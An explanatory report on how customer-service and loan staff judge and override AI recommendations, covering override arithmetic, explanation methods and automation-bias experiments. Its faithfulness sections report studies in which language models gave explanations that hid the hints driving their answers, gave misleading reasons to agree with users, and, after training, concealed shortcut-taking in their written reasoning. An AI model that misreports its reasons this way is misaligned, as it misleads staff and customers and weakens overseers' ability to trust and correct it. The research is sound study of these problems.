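# Explaining AI recommendations to customer-service staff: when they can understand and override them

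## What assist tools recommend and what it means to override them

Agent-assist software shows employees suggestions while they handle a customer's case, such as the likely cause of a fault, a paragraph of policy, a reply to send, or a decision to grant or refuse a request. Contact-centre workers, loan servicers and claims handlers use such tools, and they may accept, edit or reject a recommendation. Employers keep a person involved partly so that somebody can answer for the decision, and partly in the hope that the person will catch the tool's mistakes. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes catching mistakes as a central promise of keeping a human in the loop, but notes that in practice people often cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Some tools therefore also show an explanation, such as the factors behind a score, the source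 of a passage or a confidence figure.

In an invented but ordinary case, a borrower phones her lender and asks to put off two monthly payments. The employee opens her account, and the tool recommends refusing, with the note "stable employment, no hardship on file". The borrower says she lost her job nine days ago. The system has no record of this, and the lender's policy allows a deferral after a loss of income. The recommendation fits the record but is wrong on the facts. Only the facts matter to the borrower, so "right" and "wrong" below mean right or wrong given the facts and the lender's policy, whatever the record contains.

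### Kinds of recommendation

The simplest output is retrieved policy text. When an employee searches for "deferral", the tool brings up the lender's rule. The employee accepts the result by relying on the passage, or rejects it by looking for another passage or asking a supervisor, and rarely needs to edit it. A rule that is outdated or meant for another kind of loan can lead to a wrong answer, but the employee has another chance to notice the mistake when applying the rule to the caller's situation.

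Staff can send a drafted reply to the customer unchanged. *The economic trade-offs of large language models* (Howell, Christian and colleagues, 2023) describes a product from the software company LivePerson that lets staff send a draft, edit and send it, or ignore it. Nine employees of one retailer judged drafts from the language models of the time. For the best-rated model, they would have sent 69% of drafts unchanged, edited 14% and ignored 17%. When they judged replies that a colleague had sent, they would have sent only 77% unchanged and ignored 10%. Much editing and ignoring is therefore a matter of taste, and a company that treats its edit rate as the rate of caught mistakes will overestimate how many mistakes its staff catch. An override is a rejection or a material change. Changing "we cannot defer your payment" to "we can, if you send proof" is an override, but swapping "Dear" for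 "Hi" is not. A mistake here may lead to a second call, or it may commit the lender to a promise.

Next steps are recommended actions for the employee, such as asking for a payslip, offering a payment plan, passing the caller to collections, or closing the case. Staff accept a next step by taking it, edit it by changing an amount or the order of steps, and reject it by doing something else. The harm from a wrong step can stay hidden for a long time. A borrower who is sent to the collections team when she should have gone to the hardship team may never learn that a deferral was available.

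The refusal in the loan case belongs with scores and decisions about a customer. An employee can confirm the refusal, change its terms (one month's deferral, say) or grant the request. With a bare score, such as an 80% risk of default, staff can usually edit only the data behind it, and they go against the score by making a different decision. A wrongful refusal can mean a missed payment, fees, a damaged credit record and perhaps a default, while a wrongful deferral means that the lender waits for money it was due. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) included both kinds of mistake in a lending experiment, reported in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Among twelve loan applications, the tool wrongly advised lending on two and refusing on two. They also point out that such mistakes are hard to count outside the laboratory, because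 a lender sees the outcome only of the option it chose. If it refuses the deferral, nobody finds out how the deferral would have gone.

Noticing a mistake in any kind of recommendation and undoing it are separate abilities. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls them monitoring and intervention, and says that intervention requires, among other things, the opportunity, capability and resources to stop, override or modify an output. An employee who knows that a recommended refusal is wrong has monitored the tool successfully, but cannot intervene if the only button on the screen is "confirm".

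### Automation bias and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output and give too little weight to other information. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists it among the reasons human reviewers miss erroneous or unfair outputs. It produces commission errors, which are acting on wrong automated advice, and omission errors, which are missing a problem because the system did not flag it. An employee who hears about the job loss but refuses the deferral because the tool recommends refusal makes a commission error. An omission error can occur when the lender's tool normally flags hardship but does not do so for this caller. The employee does not ask why the caller wants more time, and the caller does not volunteer the reason. A log of overrides will not show this error because there was no flag to override.

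Over-reliance and under-reliance describe what people did and leave open why they did it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In the deferral case, with a tool that recommends refusal, the possibilities are these:

| | Staff follow the refusal | Staff override the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal is right** (no loss of income) | Right outcome | Under-reliance: a deferral that policy does not allow |
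| **Refusal is wrong** (the caller has lost her job) | Over-reliance: the mistake goes through | Right outcome: staff caught the mistake |

Two rates summarise the table. The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that staff override, and the false-override rate is the share of right recommendations that staff override. An overall accuracy figure mixes the two, so *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) argues for evaluating people's responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately.

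Published figures do not always use the same denominators. For instance, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance only where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, which excludes cases where both would have made the same mistake. Those cases also matter for diagnosing why people accept wrong advice. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, add what the person would have decided alone to the table, which gives eight patterns instead of four. Someone who accepts wrong advice may have been right at first and given way, which they class as automation bias, or may have been wrong from the start. A contact centre can rarely tell which happened because its staff see the recommendation before they have settled on their own view, so over-reliance in the log is consistent with automation bias but does not prove it.

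### When overriding improves the result

Suppose the lender's tool makes 1,000 recommendations to grant or refuse, of which 900 are right, and that every override reverses the outcome, turning a wrong decision into a right one or vice versa. Without review, 900 customers get the right decision.

Now staff review all 1,000 recommendations. They catch 40 of the 100 wrong ones but also overturn 45 of the 900 right ones. The result is 900 − 45 + 40 = 895 right decisions, so the lender has paid for a review that left its customers slightly worse off. Had staff overturned only 18 right recommendations, the result would have been 922. Staff overturned just 5% of the right recommendations and caught 40% of the wrong ones, but because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one, the false overrides still outnumbered the corrections.

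In general, let *a* be the tool's accuracy, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-override rate. The share of right decisions after review is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

and this exceeds *a* exactly when (1 − *a*)*d* > *af*, that is, when

*d* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

If a tool is 90% accurate, staff review improves on it only when the share of wrong recommendations staff catch is more than 9 times the share of correct ones they overturn. At 98% accuracy, it must be more than 49 times. Staff who catch 40% of wrong recommendations and overturn 5% of correct ones have a ratio of 8, just short of what is needed at 90% accuracy. If they overturn only 2% of correct ones, the ratio is 20, which is enough. Schoeffer and colleagues prove the same condition in another form, showing that review beats the tool alone only if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones.

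The condition means that overrides that improved results with one tool can worsen them after a company upgrades to a more accurate one. If the staff with the ratio of 20 get a tool that is right 98% of the time and keep the same habits, then in every thousand cases they catch 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations and overturn about 20 of the 980 right ones. That leaves about 968 right decisions, 12 fewer than if they had accepted every recommendation. With the old tool, the same habits added 22 right decisions per thousand.

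Schoeffer and colleagues also derive a limit that a manager can check from an override log and an estimate of the tool's accuracy, without knowing which overrides were correct. If staff override more than twice the tool's error rate, they end up less accurate than the tool alone, because more than half of their overrides replace correct recommendations even if they catch every mistake. The limit is 20% of recommendations for a tool that is 90% accurate and 4% for one that is 98% accurate. Staying below the limit doesn't guarantee good results. Staff who override exactly 10% of a 90%-accurate tool's recommendations may end up anywhere from 80% to 100% accurate, and should expect 82% if they choose which to override at random. In a small sample, staff can also beat the tool by luck. If seven of ten recommendations are right, a person who overrides three at random has an 18% chance of doing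 so.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses signal detection theory, a method for describing how well people tell a signal from noise, to separate two things that an override rate combines: the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and a general readiness to accept advice, right or wrong. A manager who urges everyone to be more sceptical changes only the readiness, so staff override more of the wrong recommendations but also more of the right ones. To catch more wrong recommendations without overturning more right ones, staff have to get better at telling them apart. Under the equal-variance version of the model used in the paper, the staff who caught 40 wrong recommendations and overturned 45 right ones could catch 60 only by overturning about 115, which would leave 845 correct decisions. On these assumptions, they would do better with the same skill by overriding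 only when they felt much surer. They would then catch about 19 wrong recommendations and overturn about 10 right ones, leaving about 909 correct decisions.

The assumption that an override always reverses the outcome fits a choice between granting and refusing, but it fits drafted replies poorly because an employee can reject a wrong draft and write another wrong answer. If only 80% of the overrides of wrong recommendations lead to a right outcome, the required ratio at 90% accuracy rises from 9 to 11.25. However, several replies to a customer may be acceptable, in which case overriding a good draft does little harm beyond the lost time.

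### Unequal costs and the time spent checking

So far a wrongful refusal and a wrongful deferral count the same, which few borrowers would accept. Let a missed mistake cost *M* and a false override cost *F*. Review then reduces the total cost of errors when

*d* / *f* > [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × (*F* / *M*)

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for rejecting AI output in the same way, from the odds of right to wrong multiplied by the cost ratio.

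Suppose a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful deferral, and the tool is 90% accurate on both kinds of advice. When it recommends refusing, the required ratio drops from 9 to 1.8, and review by the staff who lost five decisions per thousand becomes clearly worthwhile. When it recommends granting, the relative harms are reversed and the required ratio rises to 45. The same employee using the same tool should therefore be fairly quick to overturn a refusal and very slow to overturn a grant, which a single target for the override rate cannot reflect.

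Checking also takes time. If each of the 1,000 reviews takes one minute and the net gain is 22 right decisions, each additional right decision takes about 45 minutes of staff time. That may be worthwhile for a deferral but far too much for a greeting. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models the trade-off as a search. Finding a mistake takes some average time, repairing it takes more, and a mistake that slips through takes someone even longer to deal with later. Checking is worthwhile only when the tool's error rate exceeds the search time divided by the difference between the later time and the repair time. If a mistaken refusal takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to unwind later, the threshold is about 0.85%. If a mistake in a routine reply takes one minute to find, one to repair and a 20-minute follow-up call if missed, the threshold is about 5%. A tool that errs 2% of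 the time would need checking on refusals but not on routine replies. The model leaves out cases where checkers change a right answer to a wrong one, so the real thresholds are somewhat higher.

Companies do not always count the effects of a tool's mistakes along with the time it saves. Howell and colleagues estimated the savings from drafted replies by assuming that a message normally takes 30 seconds, and that staff save 25 seconds by accepting a draft, save 20 by editing it and lose 5 by ignoring it. They left out the consequences of sending a wrong reply and assumed that staff read every draft carefully, though they acknowledged that the risk needed study. Their calculation therefore counts ignoring a draft as a loss even when the draft would have misinformed a customer. Lijo calculates that, in the model with a five-minute search time, a worker who believes the tool errs ten times less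 often than it does saves about 12 minutes per task before the extra mistakes are counted, but loses about 33 once somebody has dealt with them. These figures assume that the tool errs often enough that even this worker still does some checking. In the loan case, the borrower or the colleague who takes her complaint would have to deal with the mistakes.

### Two grounds for overriding

For a single call, the break-even condition determines how strong the evidence for an override must be. If wrongly overriding and wrongly following the tool are equally harmful, and the tool is 90% accurate, an employee should override only on evidence at least nine times as likely to appear when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. Vague unease about the refusal will seldom be that strong. An employee can get stronger evidence in two ways, by having information the tool lacks or by seeing that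 the tool has misused the information it has.

The tool has no information about the unrecorded job loss. Campagner and colleagues call such situations, which they describe as relatively uncommon, "broken leg" cases, after an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may predict very well who goes to the cinema each week, but anyone who knows that a regular visitor has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person. The 90% figure doesn't apply to these cases because it is an average over all callers. Among callers who lost a job last week, perhaps only three refusals in ten are right. The required ratio is then 3/7, which is less than one, so an employee who overturned every refusal in that group without further thought would still improve on the tool.

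The employee has to know that the tool really lacks the information. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) notes that in many settings people have no clear idea of what the model can and cannot see. If the tool had already registered that the borrower's salary stopped arriving, an employee who overrides because of the job loss is counting the same fact twice. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) reports simulations in which combining human and machine on the same case helped less as the information they held overlapped more. The employee also has to check new information. A letter from the borrower's former employer is better evidence than her word but takes days to arrive, so a sensible employee might grant one month now and decide on the other when the letter comes.

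The employee's situation is different when the tool misuses information it already has. In the job loss case, a colleague might have typed the news into the account notes last week while the tool read only the employment field, or the tool might have applied the deferral rule for car loans to a mortgage. The employee has no new fact to add, and the proof of the mistake is already on file, so the mistake is easy to verify once somebody thinks to look.

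The two grounds for an override require different explanations. To spot missing information, the employee needs to see what the tool took into account and how old it was. For example, "employment: stable, last updated in March" is enough to show that the tool did not consider a job loss nine days ago. Spotting misuse requires an explanation of how the tool actually used the data to reach the refusal. If the tool displays "stable employment" but refused because of a late payment two years ago, an employee who disproves the displayed reason has not tested the real one, and the refusal may still be right.

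## How explanations are produced and whether they are true to the model

The note beside the refused deferral, "stable employment, no hardship on file", could have been produced in several ways. Software might have calculated it from a score, a search might have pulled it from the account, or a language model might have written it after the decision. The employee sees the same text in each case, but the methods answer different questions. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) collects such questions from earlier work, including what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and which earlier cases received the same recommendation.

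### Factor attributions and reason codes

A factor attribution divides a model's score among the inputs that produced it. A common method is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Software applies it to models under the name SHAP. The method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

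Suppose the refusal came from a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a stronger case for refusing. The model used two facts, that the borrower has missed payments before and that her card balance is near its limit. The score is 0.40 with neither fact, 0.55 with only the missed payments, 0.50 with only the high balance, and 0.82 with both.

| Order of adding | Missed payments add | Near-limit balance adds |
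|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15 | 0.82 − 0.55 = 0.27 |
| Balance first | 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 | 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 |
| Average | **0.235** | **0.185** |

The averages sum to 0.42, which is the whole distance from 0.40 to 0.82. Together the two facts add 0.17 more than they do separately, and the method gives half of that extra to each. For *n* factors, the share of factor *i* is

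φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *v*(*S*) is the score with only the factors in the set *S*, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out *i*. Twenty factors have more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample or uses shortcuts that particular types of model allow.

Most models cannot run with a blank input, so to make a prediction "with neither fact", the software replaces the missing facts with values from other borrowers. The choice of borrowers affects the result. If all of them had missed payments too, the missed payments would contribute nothing. An employee who reads "missed payments: +0.235" therefore needs to know which borrowers the software used for comparison.

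The attribution is entirely true to the model, but the refusal is still wrong because the model's input did not include the job loss. For the same reason, the job loss cannot appear in the table, whatever order the factors are added in. The two contributions already add up to the full 0.42, so there is no remainder to show that something is missing. A third row for the employment field would not help either, since the field is still set to "stable".

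Lenders often reduce attributions to reason codes, which are short standard phrases. The software ranks the factors, keeps the top few and looks up a phrase for each, here perhaps "missed payments" and "balance near limit". This omits how much each factor contributed, as well as all the lower-ranked factors. If employment is not on the list, the employee cannot tell whether the model lacked that information or whether it ranked fifth.

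### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have produced a different result, such as "the lender would grant the deferral if there were no missed payments". *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the input closest to the original for which the model gives a different output. For a scoring model, software can search for it by changing inputs, rerunning the model and keeping the smallest change that reverses the decision.

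Suppose the lender refuses a deferral at any score of 0.55 or more. Without the missed payments, the borrower's score falls from 0.82 to 0.50 and she gets her deferral, but removing only the high balance leaves it at 0.55 and she is still refused. The Shapley figures would mislead an employee who used them to predict this, because subtracting the 0.235 attributed to the missed payments from 0.82 gives 0.585, which suggests that she would be refused even without them. Staff who have to tell a customer what would change the outcome need the counterfactual.

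When a language model makes the recommendation, developers can ask the same model to write the counterfactual. Kalyvas and colleagues tested this with ten open-weight models on film reviews and on pairs of sentences. Each model labelled a text, edited it as little as possible so that its own label would change, and then labelled the edited version. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the researchers asked the models to name their main reasons before editing, the edits looked more sensible to people, because they were smaller and fell more often on words that human annotators had marked as important. However, these edits changed the label less often, so they were a worse guide to how the model decides.

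*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports a more pessimistic finding, a trade-off in which models proposed either changes so large that they trivially altered the result or misleading changes that did not alter it. "She would qualify with no debts and twice the income" may be true of the model but is no use to the borrower. The tool can easily catch the misleading changes by running the altered case before showing the explanation and discarding the explanation if the recommendation stays the same.

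### Links to source passages

A tool that cites policy text typically cuts the lender's documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the employee's question the same way and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A language model then writes an answer from those passages and marks which passage goes with each sentence. Other tools write the answer first and look for supporting passages afterwards, so a citation may link to text that the tool did not use to write the answer.

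For the borrower, whether the passage supports the answer matters more than whether the model used it. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) used human reviewers to check four AI search engines and found that only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations, while 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were not supported by the sources it cited. These systems are older than today's and searched the open web, which is harder than searching one lender's policy library, so the figures are a poor guide to citation accuracy in a contact centre.

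A source link has an advantage over a factor score because the employee can open it and read the source. Reading it takes time and does not catch every error. For example, a passage from the car-loan rule can support every sentence of an answer that is wrong for a mortgage.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score may be the probability that a model assigns to its own output. Developers can also ask a language model to state its confidence as a number, or run the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Some search tools display the similarity between the question and the passage as a percentage, but this is not the chance that the answer is right.

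A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, recommendations marked 90% are right 90% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups recommendations by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 900 are right. It marks 600 of them as 98%, and 558 of those (93%) are right. It marks the other 400 as 90%, and 342 of those (85.5%) are right. The gaps are 5 and 4.5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 4.8 points.

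Language models can become less well calibrated when they are trained to be assistants. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported a calibration error of 0.007 on a set of exam questions before this training and 0.074 after it. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that models asked to state their confidence mostly gave figures between 80% and 100% and were overconfident. Newer models may be better or worse calibrated, and a company can find out only by comparing its own tool's confidence scores with outcomes. This is difficult for refused deferrals because nobody observes their outcomes.

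Even good calibration would not be enough to show staff which recommendations are wrong. If 900 of 1,000 recommendations were right, a tool that marked every one 90% would have a calibration error of zero but would not help staff find the 100 wrong ones. A well-calibrated tool may also show 90% for a borrower who has just lost her job, because the model cannot distinguish such borrowers from others.

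### Rationales written by a language model

A written rationale can come from a model that had no part in the decision. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used such rationales in an experiment on advice from several AIs. A decision tree made each prediction, SHAP identified the three factors that contributed most, and GPT-4o turned them into a short explanation. To reduce the risk of invented reasons, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to supplement the listed factors, not replace them. An employee who reads such an explanation still sees only a paraphrase of three factors from a longer list, and either the selection or the wording can introduce a mistake.

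Increasingly, the same language model makes a recommendation and explains it. It receives the account and the policy, then writes "refuse" followed by a reason, or writes out its reasoning followed by the recommendation. In either order, the explanation can be fluent and correct about policy without describing the computation that produced the recommendation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and that models may give coherent but misleading reasons, for instance to agree with the user.

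### Testing for faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it states what actually produced the recommendation. One way to test this is to change an input, then compare whether the recommendation changed with whether the explanation had mentioned that input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) calls the first influence and the second mention, and proposes rewarding a model during training whenever the two match. A model can fail by leaving out a factor that mattered or by citing one that did not. In the loan case, a tester would change only the employment field, from "stable" to "ended". If the tool still refuses, "stable employment" probably did not decide the outcome.

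"Probably" is needed because a decision can have more causes than it requires. With the scores above and a lender that refuses at 0.45 or more, removing the missed payments leaves 0.50 and removing the high balance leaves 0.55. The lender still refuses in both cases, so the test would suggest that neither factor mattered, although removing them together lowers the score to 0.40 and reverses the decision. Testers can avoid this error by recording how far the score moves as well as whether the decision changes. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues more broadly that existing tests do not suit language models' self-explanations, partly because asking a model for an explanation can alter its performance.

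In the other common test, testers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using hints such as a suggested answer. The hints reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

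Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can also leave out what influenced their answers. Anthropic's researchers tested two in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) also reports the Anthropic researchers' finding that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

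Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 exam questions and six types of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged it in 69.7% of them, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The type of hint affected this rate much more than the size of the model did. Models acknowledged a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, an expert's opinion 53.9%, and a claim that they had given the same answer before 35.5%. Account files contain plenty of material like the last two, such as a supervisor's comment that a case "looks like a refusal" or a record of an earlier refusal. None of these studies used account files, but the results give reason to suspect that a tool could follow such a note and cite policy as its reason.

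The percentages depend heavily on who is judging. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, a difference Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgment. For hints that gave an expert's opinion, a second method that began by matching keywords gave 97.3%, while the main judge gave 53.9%. Much of that gap may come from explanations that mention the professor without stating that the answer relies on the professor's opinion, which is what an employee needs to know.

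Staff usually see a model's final answer rather than its working, and the answers mentioned the hint much less often. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned it in about 87.5% of their workings and about 28.6% of their answers. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its workings and in none of its answers. A tool that displays only the answer can therefore hide an influence that is plain in the working.

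Training can also make a model's written reasoning less faithful. Google disclosed an example when it released Gemini 4 Argon, the model presented in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts rose by 26% over the run, while mentions of them fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions held roughly steady.

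A lender could make the same mistake by deliberately penalising a model for rationales that mention a customer's postcode. The postcode may then disappear from the rationales but still affect the decisions. Google's result is a reason to test for that influence directly, by changing the postcode and rerunning the case.

### Using a rationale that may be unfaithful

Self-explanations can be useful even when they score low on planted cues. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short profiles of patients, employees, bank customers and others. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different profile, with and without its explanation. The explanations raised the share of correct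 predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which was 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. (An increase from 70% to 79% correct, for example, is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%.) A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when those models were stronger, so self-explanations seem to contain some information that other models lack.

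Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. For most of the strongest models, the figure was 6% to 8%. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car go straight and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered the car into the men. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations improved people's predictions too, but also made them more confident, which is a problem when the explanation is misleading.

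An employee on a call, however, has to decide whether this borrower should get her deferral, and seldom needs to predict the tool. A defender of imperfect rationales can say that the text therefore only needs to work as an argument. For example, "Policy requires a loss of income, and the account shows none" makes two claims that the employee can check. If both are true and the policy leaves no other route to a deferral, the refusal is justified whatever went on inside the model. If either is false, the stated case for refusing fails, and the employee has to decide on the merits. Employees can use a colleague's reasons in much the same way, without knowing what went on in the colleague's brain.

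The reply is sound for decisions that follow from written rules and checkable facts, but weaker for others. No rule lets a few true statements settle whether a borrower's default score is right. "She has missed payments" may be true without showing that the score should be 0.82. A rationale can also make only true claims but omit one that would have helped the borrower. And if a model relies on something it should ignore, staff who check only the stated claims will keep confirming them and never notice the pattern. Finding it requires testing the tool across many cases, which staff cannot do during a call.

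Staff also have to check the claims against what the caller says, because checking "stable employment, no hardship on file" against the account would show no discrepancy.

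## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

Research on automation bias began with simulated flight. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants a reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, while others monitored the instruments without it. Participants with the computer missed events that it failed to report, and followed its wrong advice even when the instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) later attributed such errors largely to attention, because people with several tasks look less often at the one that a trusted machine seems to be handling.

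Those aids are now obsolete, but *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 newer experiments with 19,774 participants in total. Trust in the tool and the complexity of the task contributed most to automation bias, while professional experience and domain knowledge protected against it most. Eleven of the experiments concerned healthcare and none concerned customer service. The review cannot show how common automation bias is, because its search terms favoured papers that mention automation bias, over-reliance or cognitive bias.

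### How often people follow wrong advice

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 crowd workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. On each screen, workers saw a table from a company report and a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong.

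The workers caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of numbers that broke the definition rules, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Workers spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds). A refusal that applies the car-loan rule to a mortgage resembles the mistakes they usually missed, so staff may miss the error even with the right rule beside it.

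Nobody in this experiment worked without suggestions, so some of the workers might have made the same mistakes alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images unaided, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing. In 38 of 560 assisted assessments (7%), someone who had been right alone followed a wrong AI estimate across the threshold, and in 29, someone who had been wrong alone followed a right AI estimate across it.

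The AI still made the estimates more accurate on average. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A tool can therefore improve people's work overall while also leading them into mistakes they would not have made alone. Some of the 38 changes may not be due to the AI, because a person's estimates vary over time and no group repeated the task without help.

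Wrong advice from a language model can do more damage. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the whole difference arose in the three altered cases, accuracy there was about 29 percentage points lower. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without the tool.

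*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an older experiment with management consultants that included a group that worked without AI. The researchers chose one task because the AI would get it wrong. According to Mollick, one of the researchers, 84% of consultants working without AI solved it, compared with only 60% to 70% of those using AI.

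### The effort of making a correction

Half of the workers checking emissions had to enter the right number whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Workers who had to enter a correction rejected fewer suggestions and missed more mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this result as evidence that people's preference for mental shortcuts encourages automation bias.

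However, the extra step also made workers reject fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% in the other group, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for workers' characteristics and time spent. In signal detection terms, the step made workers more willing to accept suggestions but no better at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

A lender creates the same imbalance if staff can confirm a refusal with one click but must write a justification to overturn it. It should expect fewer overrides, both correct and mistaken. That may suit recommendations to grant a deferral, where a mistaken override does the greater harm, but it is a poor arrangement for refusals. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge a suggestion and another do the work that follows a rejection, so that reviewers do not add to their own work by rejecting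 it.

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers did not improve accuracy, though the bonus may have been too small. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 participants selected job candidates with an AI dashboard. Telling participants that the AI could make mistakes led them to check more thoroughly, and those who checked more made better decisions. Stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect on checking.

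### Time pressure

The pathology experiment put a 10-second countdown on half of the images. Professionals changed a right answer to a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments each. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

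The evidence that hurried people rely more on the tool is firmer. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each estimate moved from the person's earlier answer towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it). The average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown. Whether this does harm depends on how good the advice is, and in this experiment the AI was very accurate on only about half of the images. Results elsewhere conflict, and some earlier experiments found that people relied less on automation when time was short. A countdown on every image also differs from a queue of callers, where an employee can relieve the pressure by hurrying through the easy cases.

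### Attitudes to AI and a warm manner

A week before the emissions task, some of the workers answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with a less favourable view rejected more suggestions, both right and wrong, and were more accurate overall. This doesn't necessarily mean that companies should pick sceptics as reviewers.

The result depends on how bad the suggestions were. Only three of the seven were right, so a worker who rejected everything would have been correct 57% of the time, and one who accepted everything only 43%. By the break-even condition, review improves accuracy in this case as long as the detection rate is more than three quarters of the false-override rate. With a tool that is 90% accurate, the detection rate must be more than nine times the false-override rate, so the same scepticism that helped in the experiment could easily do harm.

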